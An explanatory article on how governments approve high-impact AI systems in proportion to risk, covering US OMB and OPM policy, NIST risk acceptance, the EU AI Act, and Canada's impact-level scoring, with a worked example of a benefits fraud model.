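# Approving high-impact AI systems in proportion to risk, and who may accept the risk that remains

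## What an approval gate decides

An approval gate is a point that an AI system may not pass until a named person or body approves it. The most common gate is between testing and live use. Once a system is in live use, its mistakes can affect people's benefit payments, job applications, medical treatment or parole hearings. Governments, armed forces and some companies use approval gates. Before a system that could do serious harm goes live, they usually require a written assessment of what could go wrong and the signature of someone with the authority to accept the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

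Some risk always remains, and this is the starting point of *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the 2018 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) manual that US federal agencies follow when they clear computer systems for use. The person at the gate can therefore decide only that the remaining risk is small enough to go ahead, given what the system is for, and not that the system is safe.

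### An imaginary benefits system

In this invented example, a government agency that pays a welfare benefit receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. It wants to use a model that ranks the claims by how suspicious they look and flags the top 5,000 for a fraud check. Of those 5,000, 1,500 are fraudulent and 3,500 are honest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
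| Fraudulent | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 3,500 | 94,500 | 98,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The model catches three quarters of the fraud. About 1,500 of the 5,000 claims it flags are fraudulent, compared with about 100 if investigators picked 5,000 claims at random. The other 3,500 or so flagged claims are honest, and an honest claim has about a one in 28 chance of being flagged.

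Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. If an investigator spends ten minutes reviewing the file and the claimant never hears of it, 3,500 unnecessary checks mostly take up the agency's time. If a flag stops the payment for six weeks, some of the wrongly flagged claimants will miss their rent. The model is the same in both cases. This is why the decision at the gate is about a system in a particular use, and why a vendor's accuracy figures are not enough to decide it.

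### From classification to monitoring

Rulebooks use different terms but follow a fairly consistent order: classify the system, assess it, add safeguards, get an independent review, decide whether to approve it, attach conditions, and monitor it.

Classifying a system means judging how serious its effects could be, and that judgment determines how much of the rest of the approval process applies. The current policy for US federal agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies. The memorandum reserves the heaviest duties for "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. It presumes that AI used to detect fraud in government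 services is high-impact. The benefits model therefore starts out as high-impact, and an official who disagrees must put the reasons in writing.

This first step matters a great deal because a system that isn't classified as high-impact avoids most of the later requirements. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported, for example, that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, thought AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that calls for extra scrutiny. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes hiring and pre-employment screening, but the presumption holds only where the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so agencies can argue that it doesn't apply to a particular system.

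The next step is the assessment, which describes the system's purpose, data and performance, and the people it could hurt. It helps to begin with the inherent risk, which TechTarget, a trade publisher, defines as the risk present before anyone has tried to reduce it. For the benefits model, the inherent risk might be that every flag automatically stops a payment, so 3,500 honest claimants a year lose their income until somebody clears them.

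Then the agency adds safeguards. For example, a caseworker must read the file before any payment stops, and claimants get a letter and a number to call. The risk that remains is the residual risk, which NIST's glossary entry *residual risk* defines as the portion remaining after security measures. Here it would include the chance that caseworkers trust the ranking too much and barely read the file, and that claimants never open the letter. Safeguards can also create new risks. If the agency keeps paying everyone until a check is complete, it protects the 3,500 honest claimants but also keeps paying the 1,500 fraudulent ones for a few more weeks.

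The independent review exists because the people who built a system are poorly placed to see its faults, and may not want to see them. M-25-21 calls for a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in the development, and that reviewer's comments must reach the person who accepts the risk. Under NIST's security manual, a system's owner may write a rebuttal to the assessors' findings, but the rebuttal goes into an addendum and the original findings stay unchanged, so the official who decides can read both.

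That official can approve the system, refuse it or send it back for more work. Approval often comes with conditions. The benefits agency might start with one regional office, or let the approval lapse after a year unless somebody renews it. After launch, staff monitor whether the facts behind the approval still hold, since fraudsters change their habits, and so do honest claimants when the benefit rules change. A significant modification, meaning a change big enough to make the old assessment misleading, sends the system back to an earlier step. NIST's manual allows for this and lets organisations take the steps out of order when necessary.

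The approval gate comes before live use, even though there is still little real evidence of the system's effects at that point. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Computer Security Certification and Accreditation* (1983) gives three reasons for this that also apply well to AI. Changing a running system costs far more than changing one in development, at least thirty times more on some estimates it cites. Staff get used to a system and resist restrictions on it. And once a flawed system has run for years without a visible disaster, it is hard to persuade anyone to pay for the repair, even though the lack of a disaster proves little. An agency that had been flagging honest claimants since 2021 without a lawsuit would have the same trouble getting a repair funded.

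### Accepting a risk, and what acceptance is not

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to go ahead knowing the residual risk. It is one of several ways an organisation can respond to a risk, and in practice people confuse them.

The benefits agency could reduce the risk, for example by flagging only the 2,000 most suspicious claims or by training its caseworkers better. It could avoid the risk by dropping the model and checking claims at random, but it would then miss most of the 1,500 frauds that the model finds. It could transfer the risk with a contract that makes the vendor pay compensation for wrongly stopped payments. Transfer is less effective when the harm falls on outsiders, because the vendor pays instead of the agency but the claimant has still gone six weeks without money. The agency must then either accept the risk that remains or refuse to run the model.

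Under NIST's manual, a weakness that the official accepts needs no repair plan, but it stays in the assessment report, and staff watch for changes that would make it more serious. An agency that switches on the model without asking anybody runs the same residual risk as one that went through the whole procedure, but nobody has taken responsibility for it. For the National Bureau of Standards, a main purpose of the signed statement was to make explicit a responsibility that might otherwise stay implicit.

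Approval is separate from certification, though the two are easily confused. In the 1983 guideline, certification is a technical evaluation of how far a system meets its requirements. It produces an opinion, which the guideline expressly says is not a guarantee. Approval, which the guideline calls "accreditation", is a management decision that considers the technical opinion along with other factors, such as how badly the organisation needs the system. A model may meet every technical requirement and still not bring enough benefit to justify the harm. More often, it falls short of some requirement and a manager lets it run under restrictions, which the guideline regards as the normal outcome for a flawed system already in service.

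Auditors check whether controls work and whether people followed the rules, either before launch or years after it. The guideline bars them from approving systems because this would impair their independence. An auditor who had approved the benefits model, for example, would later have to report on whether that approval was sound.

### From computer security to AI

The approval gate for AI comes from the one used for government computers. The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, wrote its 1983 guideline for "sensitive" applications, those that could cause loss or harm if they failed or if somebody tampered with them. A January 1994 guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a US defence series on computer security, described management approval as the formal acceptance of responsibility "for operating at a given level of risk", which is nearly the modern definition. NIST later replaced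 the 1983 guideline with its Special Publication 800-37. By its second revision, the 2018 manual, "authorization" had replaced "accreditation".

Through most of this history, approval was meant to protect computers and the data on them. The 1983 guideline defines security as protection against improper disclosure, modification, destruction and denial of service. The 2018 manual also counts harm to individuals, but treats it as a matter of security and privacy. The benefits model could meet the requirements of both documents, run on a server that has never been breached, and still flag 3,500 honest claims a year.

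The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal institutions use to make administrative decisions about people, or assessments that inform those decisions. Under the directive, both the review and the approval a system needs depend on its graded level of impact.

The United States followed in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It required every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who would both promote AI and oversee compliance, and it set minimum practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. A new administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. The rhetoric shifted considerably towards speed and fewer bureaucratic bottlenecks, but the requirements changed less. The new memorandum merged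 the two categories into one, high-impact AI, and kept testing, impact assessment and monitoring. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found continuity between the policies, but noted that the new list of uses presumed to be high-impact had lost some entries, on election infrastructure and on copying a person's likeness without consent.

The 2024 memorandum had Chief AI Officers help evaluate security authorisations in light of AI risks. A footnote in the 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, keeps the newer AI risk acceptance process separate from security authorisation. An agency with a system like the benefits model therefore needs both a security authorisation for the information system and a separate risk acceptance for the AI use.

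The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a different approach. It binds private companies as well as public bodies, and it puts the main duties for "high-risk" systems on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market. Those duties have yet to take effect. The provider must judge that the residual risk is acceptable, check the system against the Act's requirements, and sign a declaration that it conforms. In the terms of 1983, signing is closer to certification than to accreditation, because the signer vouches for a product that many different customers may use and may know little about any one benefits office.

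### How much scrutiny, and whose signature

An approval gate decides how much scrutiny a system needs and who can approve it. The National Bureau of Standards based both decisions on the sensitivity of the application. More sensitive applications receive a more thorough review and need approval from a more senior official. Most later rules keep some version of that scale.

The questions are still separate, because an organisation can get one right and the other wrong. A minister may sign for the benefits model based on a two-page summary that omits the 3,500 honest claims. Or statisticians may spend three months on an excellent assessment, which then goes to a manager with no budget to fix the problems they found. The 1983 guideline had a rule against the second failure, stating that officials without the authority to allocate resources for repairs "cannot realistically take responsibility"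 for the decision.

Seniority does not settle the second question either. OMB encourages agencies to assign risk acceptance to officials accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use. In the benefits agency, that is probably the head of the fraud unit, who understands the system better than anyone above them but also has targets that the model would help to meet.

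## Which systems count as high-impact

Much of the public argument about M-25-21 has been about how it defines the high-impact category, particularly the phrase "principal basis", because most of the memorandum's requirements don't apply to systems outside that category.

### The federal definition

To be high-impact, a system must first count as AI. OMB excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but adds that no system is too simple to qualify. If the benefits agency replaced its model with a rule that flagged every claim above a fixed amount, M-25-21 would not apply, even if the rule flagged the same 3,500 honest claimants. The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system.

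The definition then has two halves. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions", and when those decisions have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and similar programmes
- access to critical government services or resources
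- people's health and safety
- public safety or critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, including valuable property and classified information

People seldom disagree about whether an effect is significant. Stopping a benefit payment, for example, clearly has a significant effect. It is harder to agree on whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision, because OMB never defines "principal basis". OMB did write "a" rather than "the", so a decision can have more than one. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the final decision.

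### The presumed uses, and the way off the list

OMB lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several involve physical danger, such as traffic control, industrial robots, hazardous chemicals and the medically relevant functions of medical devices. Others involve the state's power over individuals, such as identifying suspects, forecasting crime, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers and recognizing faces in public places. The list also covers decisions about federal benefits and loans, the hiring and firing of federal staff, limits on protected speech, and some translation. It isn't exhaustive, and OMB tells agencies to use the definition of high-impact to make the final decision about whether a use qualifies.

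The presumption that listed uses are high-impact is weaker than it looks. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the 2024 policy required agencies to give details of AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The 2024 list of presumed uses had this broader trigger, although the 2024 definitions also mentioned a principal basis. The 2025 list covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis. Read literally, the presumption therefore settles that the effect is serious but leaves open whether the AI serves as a principal basis, which is the harder half of the definition. In practice, agencies apply the presumption to any AI in a listed subject area, then argue about whether it serves as a principal basis.

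When an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, "an appropriate agency official" must send written documentation of the decision to the agency's Chief AI Officer. OMB doesn't require the official who sends it to be independent of the project. The Chief AI Officer doesn't have to approve the decision but may reopen it at any time, and must share it with OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

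That procedure is lighter than the one for waivers. Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a required safeguard for a high-impact system. The officer cannot delegate that power and must recertify the waiver every year. Waiving one safeguard therefore takes a more formal process than declaring that a system is not high-impact, which removes all of them.

### The European list and its exception

The EU's AI Act also uses lists to identify high-risk AI. A system can qualify because it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, covered by the safety laws in the Act's Annex I. It can also qualify because its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections.

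As adopted in 2024, Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, do preparatory work for an assessment, or look for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper human review.

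A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exception never applies to it. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or economic situation. A model that ranks benefit claimants by how suspicious they look very probably profiles them. If its scores feed into decisions to stop payments, which Annex III covers, the model would be high-risk even if the agency's caseworkers read every file in full.

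Even without that limit, the European exception is narrower than the American one, because a score that an official weighs along with five other facts may materially influence the outcome without being a principal basis for it. The two also differ in who classifies the system. In the United States, the agency that uses the system classifies it and can point to its own procedures. In the EU, the provider classifies it, and can hardly vouch for how carefully a benefits office will read its files. The provider works from the system's intended purpose and must document the assessment before selling the system.

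The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems after delays to the technical standards and national bodies meant to support them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in Annex I products has until 2 August 2028 (Gibson Dunn, *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement*, 2026). Gibson Dunn's summary of the main changes lists none to the Article 6(3) exception.

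The amendment did narrow the other route into the category. AI that only assists the user or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component merely because it is part of a regulated product. But a component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

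### The personnel agency's argument

Although hiring is on OMB's presumed list, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advised agencies that many common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), and the memo's argument runs like this:

1. AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a serious effect.
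2. The basis of a decision is whatever in fact supplies its justification, regardless of who formally approves it.
3. When an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI-assisted work, the official's own review supplies the justification.
4. So the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for that decision, and the use is not high-impact.

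Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal", and it requires more than having a human in the loop. If officials in practice ratify the AI's output without examining the record, the output is a principal basis for the decision and the agency must apply the full safeguards. The same applies if an official's written reasons merely restate the AI's reasons for rejecting someone.

Kupor's memo sets demanding conditions for keeping résumé screening out of the high-impact category. The AI may find and summarise information in an application, but the official must consider the whole application and justify the result from the underlying documents. The result must also be one the official would have reached from those documents alone. AI that scores or ranks candidates can also stay out of the category if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers.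 The memo is advice, developed in consultation with OMB, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

The first premise comes directly from OMB. The second is OPM's own, and it is the part of the argument most open to attack, because the reason that justifies a decision can differ from what caused it. Suppose an official reads a glowing AI summary of one applicant and a flat summary of another, then reads both résumés and picks the first applicant. The first résumé justifies the choice, but the second might have justified the opposite choice just as well, and the official chose the first applicant because of the summaries.

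Kupor's condition that the official would reach the same result from the documents alone would deal with this case if agencies could tell whether it was met. To find out, an agency would have to give some officials the files without the AI's output and compare their decisions. Kupor asks agencies to check the AI's accuracy by sampling, which is useful but doesn't show whether officials would reach the same result without the AI.

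The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise. Even if the official's review is a principal basis for the decision, the AI's output may be another, since OMB's wording allows for several. The argument works only if the official's reasons leave the output with no real influence on the decision.

### The critics and OPM's reply

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But Anex-Ries worried that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome without being labelled high-impact. Anex-Ries found the evaluation of applicants the most striking example, because AI may summarise a candidate and recommend what to do with the application.

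Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, objected to the test itself. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler said that whether an output is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell", and that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That easier test would also cover a search tool that an official uses to find the right regulation.

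Critics can also cite M-25-21's statement that AI may be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight" for the decision. This rules out the argument that a human signature alone takes a system out of the category, but it doesn't refute Kupor, who repeats the statement and agrees with it. OMB made a high-impact finding possible despite human oversight, not inevitable, and the footnote about AI inside larger processes favours OPM. OPM's reading of the memorandum is defensible, but only for an office where officials actually examine the record. Because people tend to defer to machine output, there is a serious possibility that they won't.

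OPM replies that agencies had been erring in the other direction. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies were "overly cautious" and too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He blames incentives, because a human resources employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while other parts of the agency get the benefit of faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and applicants take other jobs while they wait.

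Starr is surely right about some uses. An AI tool that calculates average hiring times from completed cases makes no decision about any applicant, and a full impact assessment for it would waste effort. But Kupor reminds agencies that a high-impact label doesn't forbid a tool. Over-classifying creates some unnecessary testing, paperwork and monitoring, and may lead people to abandon projects to avoid that work. Starr gives no figures for the extra work or the abandoned projects. Kupor also points out that a system outside the category must still comply with the ordinary rules on veterans' preference, disability access, privacy and the validity of hiring criteria.

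An agency that wrongly decides a system is not high-impact may not discover its mistake. Under OPM's model wording for a determination, the agency promises to revisit it if tests or audits show that the human review is not working as described. But M-25-21 requires ongoing monitoring only for high-impact systems, so once a system leaves the category, the agency relies on checks that OPM recommends but OMB's AI rules no longer require.

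### A ranking, a summary and a translation

The definition is hardest to apply when AI shapes what an official sees before deciding.

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, an AI ranks them, and the official carefully reads only the top 40 applications. Kupor's argument may hold for those 40, but it fails for the other 360, because nobody has reviewed their records and they are rejected only for their rank. The tool is therefore high-impact by OPM's own test, however conscientious the official is. OMB also warns that the risks of AI include cases where it isn't apparent that a decision took place, for instance because a system silently declined to act.

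The benefits model raises the same problem. At ten minutes per claim, an investigator would need about 830 hours to check the 5,000 flagged claims and about 16,700 to read all 100,000. The agency uses the ranking to avoid reading most of the files, so it can't also claim that an official independently reviewed them all. Although the agency can say that unflagged claimants aren't harmed, since they get their money, the ranking alone selects the 3,500 honest claimants who are checked, and if a flag stops a payment, nothing else justifies stopping it.

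A summary that omits a fact is harder to classify, because its role depends on whether the user also reads the source. Say a benefits caseworker uses an AI summary of a claimant's file, and the summary leaves out a hospital letter that explains three missed appointments. The omission does no damage if the caseworker reads the whole file, since the summary is then just a convenience. But if the caseworker reads only the summary, it is a principal basis for any decision that follows.

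Many offices will fall in between, with the caseworker reading the summary and checking its references against the file. Kupor considers this kind of traceability important. Checking references is a good way to catch false statements, because the caseworker can see when the cited page doesn't support a claim. But if the summary omits the hospital letter, no reference will lead the caseworker to it, even if every reference given is correct.

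Translation in an asylum interview is presumed to be high-impact, even though a translator decides nothing, because OMB's list includes translation "for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision or action". If the software turns "May" into "March", the officer may notice that the date contradicts an earlier statement and conclude that the applicant is lying. An officer who doesn't speak the language can't check the English text against what the applicant said, so the independent review of the source that Kupor's argument relies on is missing.

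Anex-Ries has also seen a looser argument in several agencies' inventories, that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly. OMB's list counts against this argument because it includes translation, and translation tools don't make the decision. By contrast, the recitals of the EU's AI Act, its explanatory preamble, give the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that may qualify for the exception. Translating a live interview is much harder to call preparatory, because the translated words are themselves the evidence.

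### What agencies reported for 2025

Each year, most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, and agencies labelled 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact. Agencies initially presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then decided those uses were not.

The total is rough. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and asks the rest to include projects in development and recently retired ones. It also lets agencies report some very common uses collectively, including drafting text and summarising long reports, unless they are high-impact. So an agency that decides its summarising tool isn't high-impact may not need to list it separately. The number of agencies is also uncertain. Brookings counted 41, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000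 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported 56.

The counts below vary widely between agencies. They come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reconstructs OMB's published data.

| Agency | High-impact uses | All reported uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | 9 | 33 | 27% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
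| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |

Some of the variation between agencies reflects the work they do. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research, and that the three possible high-impact uses it had examined did not meet the criteria. Differences in mission explain the gap between Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services less convincingly, since both do a great deal of work on health.

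Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services seem to read the definition differently. GovExec's examples of high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs include a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for a call centre. The voice bot might be an example of the over-classification Starr complains about. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that Health and Human Services was planning a tool to make "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays. The department had neither labelled the tool high-impact nor listed it as presumed high-impact, although a first round of scoring can easily determine which essays get a serious reading.

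Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories to see whether the new definition had changed how agencies labelled them. Of the uses previously labelled as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including tools for sorting threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies said the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained a label. Some agencies removed more labels around the compliance deadline in April 2026.

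These numbers don't show that agencies in general are overly cautious, but they can't refute Starr either, because an inventory doesn't record the projects that people were too nervous to start. They also don't prove that agencies are evading the rules. FedScoop noted that the published information doesn't reveal whether Health and Human Services has misclassified anything.

The department's refugee office, for example, receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children it has released from its care, more than its staff can keep up with. In 2024 it listed an AI tool that would recommend which forms to deal with first, and treated it as high-stakes. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry, but it describes only extracting data and checking that the forms are complete, and the office judged that use not to be high-impact. That judgement is reasonable if the tool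 no longer influences the order in which staff read the forms, and therefore which children's cases wait, but the published justification is too short for an outsider to tell.

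## How scrutiny grows with the level of risk

Few people dispute that riskier systems deserve more scrutiny. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises more formal and robust human oversight for high-risk processing of personal data and accepts lighter arrangements for the rest. Rule-makers still have to decide where the extra scrutiny starts and what it consists of. US federal policy sets a single threshold and requires seven practices only for systems above it. Canada scores each system, places it in one of four impact levels, and adds requirements as the level rises.

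### One threshold and seven practices

In M-25-21, OMB requires agencies to do the following for every high-impact use:

1. Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and prepare a plan for reducing its risks. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or data must find another way to test, such as sending the service queries and studying the outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it during the system's life.
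3. Monitor the AI for poor performance and harmful effects, including those caused by changes in the data or the way people use it.
4. Train the people who operate the AI, and check that they can interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide human oversight and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe when practicable.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
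7. Give users and the public a way to comment on the AI, where appropriate, and use their comments in decisions about it.

Much of the approval process happens within the impact assessment, which contains the independent review and the signature that accepts the risk.

The high-impact category has no grades. The same seven items apply to a voice bot in a call centre and a system that forecasts crime if an agency labels both high-impact. OMB allows for differences in risk by instructing agencies generally that risk management should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk", and by using qualifiers such as "when practicable" and "when appropriate". It also tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. If the benefits agency had already approved its fraud model for one region, it could probably reuse much of the assessment for the next.

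This lets an agency focus its effort on the riskiest systems. But an outsider who sees that one system was tested for two days and another for two months can't easily tell whether the first was less risky or the agency rushed.

### Evidence, independence and seniority

An organisation can increase scrutiny by collecting more evidence, using a more independent reviewer, or sending the decision to a more senior approver, and each of these solves a different problem.

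If nobody at the benefits agency has measured how many honest claimants the model flags, the agency needs more evidence, which a minister's signature can't supply. If the model's developers produced the figure of 3,500, the agency needs somebody independent to check how they got it. If people trust the figure but disagree about whether it is tolerable, the agency needs an official senior enough to answer for the choice, because more testing won't settle the disagreement.

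The high-impact label mainly increases the amount of evidence required. Every high-impact system gets the same kind of reviewer, someone inside the agency who was not involved with the system. Agencies largely decide how senior the approver should be.

In Canada, all three can change with the impact level, though the evidence changes least. Every project in scope completes the same questionnaire, because the answers determine the level. Higher levels add an analysis of the effects on different groups, review by one or two outside experts, and a more senior approver. They also add duties largely unrelated to scrutiny before approval, such as explaining refusals to the people affected.

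### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department has taken to manage that risk. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and publish the second result.

The risk questions cover six areas:

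| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Each scored answer is worth a fixed number of points. For example, "Yes" adds three points and "No" adds none in a sample question from the Government of Canada's notes to the tool's source code. Some questions are factual, such as whether the system uses personal information, while others call for judgement. Under the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments rate the possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and give their reasons.

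The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultations and 67 for measures such as audit trails, appeal processes and checks on data quality. The calculation then goes like this:

1. Add up the risk answers to get the raw score, out of 169.
2. Add up the mitigation answers, out of 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, deduct 15% of the raw score. Otherwise deduct nothing. The result is the current score.
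4. Divide the current score by 169. A result of 0–25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and 76–100% is Level IV (very high).

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 points to earn the deduction.

Suppose the benefits agency were a Canadian department and its model had a raw score of 95. That is 56% of 169, which puts the model in Level III. A mitigation score of 61 would keep it there, but with a score of 62 the agency would deduct 14.25 points from the raw score. The remaining 80.75 points are 48% of 169, which would put the model in Level II.

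Under the guidance, the deduction is 15% of the raw score, not 15 percentage points off the final result. A raw score of 110 (65%) therefore drops to 93.5 (55%), and the system remains in Level III. Subtracting 15 percentage points would have put it at 50%, in Level II.

### What each level requires

Appendix C of Canada's directive lists the requirements for each level. The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The table below follows the wording proposed before that amendment in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which is not identical to the adopted text. For example, the duty to consult lawyers is in subsection 6.3.10 of the proposal but in 6.3.12 of the adopted directive, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2026 guidance.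 The guidance also confirms that the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert; the department publishes the review or a summary | Same as Level II | At least two qualified experts; the department publishes the review or a summary |
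| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | The notice must also direct people to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation when a decision denies a benefit or service, or involves regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
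| Human decision | The system may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A human must make the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Training | How to use and explain the system, at a high level | Same as Level I | Recurring, and covers technical aspects | Same as Level III |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed stricter requirements for Level I systems, the lowest level. Under the Secretariat's 2023 version of the directive, these systems required no public notice or staff training. That version also let a department publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting an expert. The review proposed removing this option and having peer reviewers examine both the department's impact assessment and its supporting documents, whereas a journal's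 referees might never see the assessment.

The steps in the ladder are uneven, so the 15% deduction has different consequences at different scores. The next table assumes the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage.

| Level before the deduction | Raw scores in the level | Raw scores that drop a level | Requirements that disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 44–85 | 44–50 | Peer review, the analysis of effects on different groups, and individual explanations |
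| III | 86–127 | 86–100 | The final human decision, recurring technical training, and the notice's link to the explanation |
| IV | 128–169 | 128–150 | The second peer reviewer |

When a system drops from Level III or Level IV, its approver also becomes less senior.

If the benefits model dropped to Level II, the directive would no longer require a caseworker to decide before a payment stops. That caseworker was the main protection for the 3,500 honest claimants. Peer review and individual explanations would stay, because the rules on both are the same at Levels II and III. Removing the caseworker later would change how the system works, which requires an updated assessment, and the move from partial to full automation might add enough points to return the model to Level III. If the agency had planned full automation from the start, its score would already include those points, and nothing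 in the deduction would prevent full automation.

### Cliff edges

A system just below the American threshold is exempt from all seven practices, so a small difference between systems can produce a large difference in treatment. Canada spreads the change over three smaller steps. A department that successfully argues for Level II instead of Level III still has to hire a peer reviewer and explain its refusals.

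The Canadian deduction adds another sharp cutoff. A department gets 15% off its raw score once it earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, with no deduction below 62 and no further deduction above it. It could reach 62 without consulting anyone, because the other mitigation measures are worth up to 67 points. Making the deduction grow steadily with the mitigation score would remove this cutoff, although the cutoffs between levels would remain.

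The deduction has a more basic problem. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, carrying out the measures in Appendix C doesn't change a project's level. This makes sense, because if having a human make the decision lowered a system's level, the lower level would remove the requirement for a human decision. Yet the deduction allows much the same thing with other safeguards. A department can earn enough points for its audit trail and privacy protections that it no longer has to have a human make the final decision, even though neither safeguard replaces that decision.

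The case for the deduction is that it encourages departments to build in safeguards early, when they are cheap. The government could pursue this reasonable aim in other ways, such as by reviewing well-protected systems faster. It could keep the choice of safeguards separate from the approval decision by basing the first on inherent risk and the second on residual risk.

### Choosing the answers

Teams can also game the scores. A team that wants Level II instead of Level III can look up the weight of each answer in the public source code and see which answers to change to lower its score. An earlier version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page said that users' answers stayed in their browser and that they could use the tool as many times as they needed. This helps a team that is planning a project honestly, but it also means that nobody else has to see the attempts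 that scored higher than the team wanted.

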